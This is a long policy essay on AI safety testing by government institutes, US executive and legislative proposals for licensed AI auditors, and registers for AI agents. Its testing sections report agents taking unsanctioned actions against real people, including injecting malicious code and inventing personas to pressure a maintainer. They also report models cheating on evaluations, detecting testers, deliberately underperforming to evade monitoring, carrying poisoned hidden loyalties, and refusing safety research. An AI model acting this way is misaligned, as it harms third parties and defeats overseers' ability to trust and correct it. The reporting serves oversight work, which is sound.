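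The American office also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office did nearly all the work described below under the name CAISI.

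The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By May 2026, some lawmakers had drafted bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis, but none had passed. Until one does, an administration can reshape the centre about as easily as one has already renamed it.

### From agreement to report

A test starts with an agreement between the testing office and a developer. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all of the major American labs,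 a count that excludes Meta.

The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what it can do as well as what it will do for an ordinary customer. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI non-public tools and safeguard details.

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI worked on it with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the answers right. The best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that are widely distributed.

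Agents need a different kind of test. AISI puts them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. AISI runs the same challenge many times. Testers also have to read the record of each run, because checking only the final result can miss mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way.

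Afterwards the testers tell the developer what they found, and sometimes they publish a report. The developer decides what to change.

### What published tests have found

The best example of a test that helped a developer dates from September 2025. CyberScoop reported that work with NIST led OpenAI to two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its AI agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought other safeguards made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but researchers then combined them with a known way of hijacking agents. With that combination, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems an agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. This was an easy case in one respect, because the flaws exposed OpenAI's own customers and so gave the company a strong reason to fix them.

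AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail a British test in July 2026 in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%).

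In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 21% does not estimate how Mythos 5 behaves for customers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake only partly explains the misbehavior.

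As a result, AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI's account mentions no change to either model. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing that summer, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and the new model's hacking ability. Developers change many things before a release, so it is usually hard for outsiders to tell which changes a government test caused.

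GPT-6 Astra also shows why testing by a second organisation is useful. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the tests differ. But AISI published its result too late to inform the decision to release the model.

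### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the period as up to 30 days before release, but the order sets no period between the partners' access and the public's. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days (TechTarget, *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*, 2026).

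Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The section also covers much less than CAISI's tests do. Models qualify only on their cyber capabilities, so one that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. The order does not name CAISI, but CAISI's parent department is among those that the lead agencies must consult. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's work.

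The White House finalised a framework for this testing in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it on September 10. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Officials from several offices would review each model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. Companies outside the White House meetings did not know the rules, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know who is on the list of trusted partners either.

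In practice, the arrangement has looked less voluntary than it does in the order. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the administration also blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for weeks. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily. But a company may not feel free to refuse if it depends on government contracts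 or fears what the government might do.

### Testing for political dangers

Most of these tests examine whether people could use a model to hack or make weapons, and whether AI agents go beyond their instructions. Both could weaken a state, but many of the dangers to political order come from a model that does what its owner wants, as when a government uses one to watch every camera in a city. Testing the model alone can't reveal whether a government plans to do that, or whether a company has a monopoly.

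Persuasion is easier to test because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model and compare the changes with those in a control group. AISI has the skills to do this. It published large experiments on AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025 and has also studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Such an experiment can show how much one conversation changes a person's opinion, but not how a political party or company would use ten million conversations.

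To check for hidden partisanship, testers could send a model the same request twice with the party names swapped, then compare the answers. This would catch crude bias but would probably miss a model trained to favour one side only in the last week of a campaign, or only when a certain phrase appears. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting such behaviour through poisoned training data may be easier than people thought. The American centre already has a mandate to look for back doors and covert behaviour, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits that mandate to adversaries' systems, so it would not cover a secret loyalty to an American company or politician.

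Testers could check whether a model obeys unlawful orders in much the same way as they check for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI lab and checked whether they undermined safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. To test obedience, testers could simulate a ministry, have a superior tell the model to delete voters from a register in defiance of a court, and count how often it complied. Anyone who wants governments to use law-following AI will need tests like this.

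Tests of whether a model refuses illegal orders would work best for flagrant cases, because lawyers disagree about the legality of many orders. A developer could also sell the government a more obedient version than the one it submitted for testing. An office under the president would have a conflict of interest in running the tests, since it would be checking whether the model will disobey the president's officials. Courts or the legislature would be better placed to commission them.

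### Goodwill and its limits

Companies can withdraw from a voluntary system when it becomes inconvenient. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, urged Congress to make federal review compulsory after the June executive order. However, developers now share unpublished details because they expect useful advice in return, and under a mandate they might hand over only what the law requires. On balance, a legal duty still looks better, at least for access to the model, because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse voluntary testing.

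A testing requirement for American companies would not cover Chinese open models, which anyone can download. AISI estimates that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments can test open models without permission, as AISI and CAISI jointly did with the Chinese model Kimi K3, but they cannot recall a model after its release. Testing closed models early therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare for abilities that will soon be widely available.

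Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model's measured ability rose when testers let it use more computing power. In another experiment, an agent inside AISI's sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite some precautions. A model that knows who is testing it could adjust its behavior. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without detection. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Small numbers of runs also make results statistically less reliable. These problems don't weaken the case for looking for faults, but they count against any law that would treat a pass as proof of safety.

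### Who controls the testers

CAISI's recent history shows how vulnerable an office is without a statute. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director, then lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

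The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps a user do something dangerous, but guidance on how to run tests can't replace published results. Some people think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it. They may be right, but that would do little for the public if the results stayed secret.

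A statute could give the centre its own budget line and a duty to publish. A fixed term for the director is a more doubtful protection, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A duty to send every result to Congress would survive a change of director. Britain's AISI also sits inside a government department, yet it told the public about its own failed test within about ten days, which suggests that political habits matter too.

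Early access gives the executive branch power. For up to 30 days, it could hold a model that is better at breaking into computers than anything its rivals or Congress can use, though the developer will have had the model for longer. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model, but those limits belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot check whether they forbid the NSA to use it for its own hacking. Control over the list of partners may matter even more. By deciding which banks and power companies get the best defensive tools, the government can reward its friends, and the companies left out may never learn why.

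Congress has shown it can run its own tests. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, its investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a bomb plot and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but each gave usable help in less than 12 hours. Experts judged the plans largely viable. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the platforms. The companies responded by describing their work to strengthen safeguards.

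FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about GAO's tests. GAO therefore did not depend on their goodwill or on the White House, but it could examine only products already on sale. A law could give GAO the same early access as the executive branch, or at least the full results of the executive branch's tests. Each extra copy of a dangerous model increases the risk of theft, so it would be safer for GAO's staff to use the copy the government already holds, in the same secure rooms and with their access recorded in the same logs.

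## Licensed private auditors of AI developers

CAISI had $10 million a year and could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. A government in that position can build a much larger office, or it can license private firms to inspect developers and require developers to hire them. American bills call these firms independent verification organizations, and their job is to check whether developers meet the government's safety goals. This could provide inspectors whom no agency could afford, but they would be paid by the companies they inspect.

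### Regulatory markets

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an update of a 2019 paper. They argue that legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, which choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government's main job is then to check the regulators.

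Suppose a legislature decides that no model on sale may give an untrained person more help in making a pathogen than a search engine would. An agency licenses three firms as auditors. An imagined developer, Pelham, picks the one that monitors its systems continuously, because the other two would hold up each release for weeks of tests. The auditor finds that Pelham's next model gives usable laboratory advice, and tells Pelham to fix this before the launch. Pelham may change auditors but must always have one. The agency also tests a sample of models from the clients of all three firms. If models from this auditor's clients fail too often, the auditor loses its licence and Pelham has to hire another.

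Competition should reward auditors who find cheaper and better ways to reach the target. That works only if the agency can tell whether they have reached it. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, so an agency would have to judge auditors on test results, which are much weaker evidence, as AISI's experience shows. If the agency can't measure quality, Pelham will choose its auditor on price and convenience.

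### From a voluntary bargain to a duty

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A private body, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and damage. They could still bring civil rights and consumer protection claims. Ball wants several certifying bodies, so that different methods compete with each other and with the option of not joining.

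Ball would also regulate companies rather than models, because developers adjust their models almost every week. This would avoid the EU's difficulty in deciding when a modified model counts as new. The liability shield is harder to defend, because it makes certificates very valuable and so gives developers a strong incentive to seek out the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but if they failed, the public would lose the protection of both certification and the lawsuits that the shield blocks.

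State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar bargain in a 2025 California bill, SB 813. The state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and certification by one of them would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, had promoted the idea and later welcomed the federal version.

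That version appeared on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft was 269 pages long and might have gone to as many as eight committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so the sponsors split it up. They introduced the safety provisions on July 23 as the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

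Both texts drop the voluntary bargain. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, and the protection from lawsuits would go to the auditors instead of the developers.

### What the two federal texts require

The text of the June draft matches press reports of a $500 million revenue threshold, audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a three-year sunset clause. However, one clause about extra audits is written as if audits were yearly. The sunset would end the transparency duties, the audits, the preemption of state law and CAISI's new legal basis, but not the whistleblower protections. The July bill kept the six-month interval and the fines, but dropped the sunset and replaced the revenue threshold.

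| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Other outside audits | None | A yearly compliance audit for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
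| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and audit findings in aggregate | The same frameworks and model reports, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| What licensed auditors may see | Unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to narrow "access limitations" | The same, without the phrase "access limitations" |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
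| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, and $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws overridden | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The July bill is clearly better on openness than the June draft. Under the draft, a developer could have failed an audit without the public learning which developer it was. The draft's audits could also have started as late as a year after enactment, leaving time for about four rounds before the law expired.

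The July bill has narrower coverage. Its revenue threshold for licensed audits works out to about $1.7 billion a year. A laboratory that spent billions on a dangerous model but sold almost nothing would escape both kinds of audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It could therefore drop companies from the scheme as costs rose, but adding a capable, low-cost newcomer like DeepSeek would require a new law.

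Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and Pelham is big enough to need a licensed auditor. Pelham chooses the auditor, which inspects its records and systems and reports at least every six months. The auditor must send each report to Pelham and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, which makes it harder for Pelham to bargain over the wording. Pelham has 14 days to say how it will address the findings, and the auditor has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. By day 30, Pelham must send its response to the government and publish the redacted report. If the auditor thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model.

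Outside such an emergency, the bill itself doesn't require Pelham to follow the auditor's recommendations. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and also controls when the scheme starts. Pelham's duty to hire an auditor begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. The bill sets no deadline for that, so an administration that disliked the scheme could keep the duty from taking effect by licensing nobody.

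The standard is loose because auditors must judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Pelham anticipated a cure for cancer, two honest auditors could weigh that against a 1% chance of a pandemic and reach opposite conclusions. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to decide how much risk is acceptable, but this standard would leave much of that decision to the auditor.

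The bill also covers only some of the dangers to political order. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Auditors would have no duty to look for election manipulation or a secret loyalty to the company's owner, though with access to training records they would be well placed to find such a loyalty. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including surveillance that the law permits.

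### When the audited choose the auditor

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public, and it doesn't require bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a rule worth millions to a few companies costs each voter almost nothing. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later. A private auditor has a further reason to be lenient, since an unhappy client can hire another auditor. Very few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, so losing one as a client could cost an auditor a third or half of its income.

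Credit rating agencies worked under similar conditions before 2008. Banks that bundled mortgages into bonds chose an agency and paid it to rate them, and financial rules required many investors to rely on the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Moody's revenue from rating such structured products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from paying clients and the pursuit of market share, along with flawed models, thin staffing and a lack of meaningful public oversight. A Senate subcommittee reached a similar conclusion, also in 2011.

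Payment by issuers may not explain the rating agencies' whole failure, since many people with no fees at stake also believed that house prices would not fall across the country. But the fees gave the agencies a reason not to fix their models, and AI auditors will also be using immature methods.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some safety certification to manufacturers' employees, who approve parts of a design on its behalf, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that the Boeing employees acting for it had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of those employees who answered reported undue pressure.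 An international panel of aviation authorities had already found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently.

Licensed AI auditors would not be Pelham's employees, so their conflict of interest should be milder. Flying has also been very safe for decades while the FAA has delegated work, and an expert committee advising the Transportation Secretary judged the system sound in January 2020. The FAA's loss of knowledge is a more worrying parallel. A government that leaves all the testing to private firms may soon be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. Offices like CAISI and AISI would matter more under licensing because they could keep that skill inside government.

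### Remedies for lenient auditors

Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. In one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

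The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't all be credited to random assignment. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to remeasure than a model's dangers. And random assignment would change less if only three firms could audit a frontier developer than if dozens could. Even so, it would stop Pelham from dismissing an auditor for a harsh report. The FRONTIER Act has no similar provision, and the history of rating agencies suggests that one would be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds, but the final law called for a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the scheme.

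The FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, would not let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed auditor for carelessness. It would allow claims only for death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A city that lost $1 billion of property to a cyberattack, for example, could not sue the auditor.

There is a case for protecting auditors from some liability, because a small firm could not insure itself against liability for a pandemic. When Congress removed a legal shield from credit rating agencies in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings in offering documents. Sales of some bonds stalled, and within days SEC staff waived the rule that required the ratings. But the bills give auditors much more protection than this problem requires. A cap on damages at several times the audit fee would keep auditors in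 business and still make negligence expensive.

The threat of withdrawing an auditor's licence does little to deter lenient reports unless inspections are likely to expose them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing an auditor a client worth $20 million a year for five years. Honesty then costs the auditor $50 million on average. If its licence is worth $400 million and a lenient report has only a 1% chance of being exposed, through a disaster, leniency costs it $4 million on average. If the government repeats a quarter of all audits and catches the leniency whenever it does so, the expected cost of leniency rises to about $100 million, more than honesty costs.

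The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, improves the rules on withdrawing auditors' licences. Under the June draft, an auditor would have lost its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, even if it had warned the developer. The July bill spares an auditor that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A shortage of auditors could still make it hard to withdraw a licence. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. Three years later, US prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, reportedly in part because they feared losing another large firm.

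Accounting also has the most developed system for overseeing auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and publishes what it finds, including problems that people outside the firms would otherwise not know about. In August 2024 its staff reported that about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 had deficiencies so serious that the auditor's opinion lacked enough support. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so this rate overstates the problem across the market.

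The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and would require GAO to report every year on the auditors' independence. It would create no inspection staff, and it omits the $100 million a year for CAISI that was in the June draft. Routine repeat tests by a well-funded public body would probably improve the bill more than any other change, because random assignment and licence withdrawal both work better when someone can check the auditors' results. That body should not answer only to the official who grants licences. Otherwise, state capture could replace industry capture, with an administration rewarding friendly auditors and removing inconvenient ones.

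### Who gets to make the rules

Preemption has caused more public argument than anything else in the two texts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report. Congress plainly borrowed California's revenue threshold and deadline for the June draft, and New York's deadline for the July bill.

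State legislators see this as a reason to let states experiment. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a bill, HB 286, that would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge a wide range of state laws in court. Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep power over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

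Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying of the freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Her article attributes the three-year clause to the FRONTIER Act, but only the June draft contains one. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but never expires, which a state legislator might reasonably consider worse.

Both texts also set no delay for preemption but give large developers up to a year to publish the federal safety framework, so California could lose the power to enforce its own requirement months before the federal one took effect. The July bill bars "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, but a court would have to decide. A better-drafted bill would keep each state duty in force until the federal duty replacing it took effect.

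Technology companies want a single rulebook. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel Keith covered that conflicting rules burden small firms most. His example was laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect for this. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, calculated on CCIA's own assumptions.

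Neither the example nor the estimate has much bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't affect state rules on children's safety or on most uses of AI. In the three areas it covers, the burden falls on a few very rich companies that could surely manage two incident-reporting deadlines. The industry has a stronger case on audits. If ten states each licensed their own auditors, ten firms might need access to the same unreleased model, and each would be another place from which someone could steal it.

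Supporters of the June draft also point to China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning that a patchwork of state laws would cause America to fall behind. In the same article, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, calls preemption "a generational mistake" because states have acted when Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposes it too.

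However, groups that want more oversight do not all agree. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing auditors and does not write a single testing method into law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the panel that a federal law should match the strongest state protections, with courts resolving direct conflicts.

The administration has tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that only Congress can override state law this way. Pressure can still work, as in Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a milder one in May 2026, before any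 court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original act. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will still require a bipartisan deal.

The elections of November 2026 changed the terms of any such deal. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

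A floor would meet the states' main objection, but someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. If a state made developers publish every incident report, some people would consider that stronger oversight, while others would say it helped attackers. A floor would also preserve much of the variation between states that developers wanted to end, so they would have less reason to support the bill.

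By early December Trahan had not released the full text, and the House had not voted on the original. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In the new Congress, Democrats will still need a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

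## Registers and identities for AI agents

The FRONTIER Act's audits would cover a handful of companies that train very large models, and would not help a wholesaler who has shipped goods to an AI agent and cannot find out whose agent it was. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law works on people and companies because it can identify them, and that it lacks such a way to identify AI agents. To sue, a claimant needs the defendant's name, an address for delivering the legal papers, and a court with jurisdiction. When a company registers with a state, it names someone who will accept those papers, so a creditor doesn't have to trace the shareholders.

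No comparable register exists for agents. Even if the user is responsible for what an agent does, a stranger dealing with the agent often can't tell who the user is. This hardly mattered in mid-2025, because users had to enter their own name and card details for every purchase, but it becomes a serious problem once an agent works alone for days, signing contracts and hiring people.

### A register of models and a register of agents

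Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of frontier models in July 2023. Before deploying its most advanced model in a country, a developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. They set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that level.

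The proposal's most original feature is that it enforces registration through buyers. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would be legally required to stop using the model, even if its developer was foreign. Hadfield calls this an off-switch. China already has registers for algorithms and chatbots, but Hadfield found no AI-specific register in the United States.

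The register of agents would be public, because strangers need to use it. It would tie each agent to a person or company within a court's jurisdiction, and officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules. Hadfield leaves open who should pay for the harm an agent does. A legislature could make users or developers strictly liable, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few legal systems hold people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor control.

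Another option is to let agents own assets and be sued in their own name. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI. In July *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) proposed a legal entity for agents in Delaware. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, three scholars who favour such companies criticise the Argentine bill, which would make a company pay for harm its agents cause but creates no register to help victims find the right company.

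The economist Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal status, but through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Courts will need a register whichever side is right, so a government could build one before settling the argument.

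### What an agent's identity consists of

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unique identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning a copy running for a particular user with its own history and tools. A label for the underlying model isn't enough, because two copies of the same agent can serve different people and behave differently. Existing identifiers aren't enough either, because internet addresses change and several users can share one, while a login token works with only one service.

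The next part is a link, which need not be public, between the agent and a responsible person or company. Someone has to check who that is and attach their identity to the agent, as a vehicle registry does with a licence plate.

The owner then signs the agent's permissions, such as a spending limit, with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner granted the permissions and nobody has altered them since. Chan and colleagues would also allow certificates about an agent's behaviour, but these are much harder to trust. They cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

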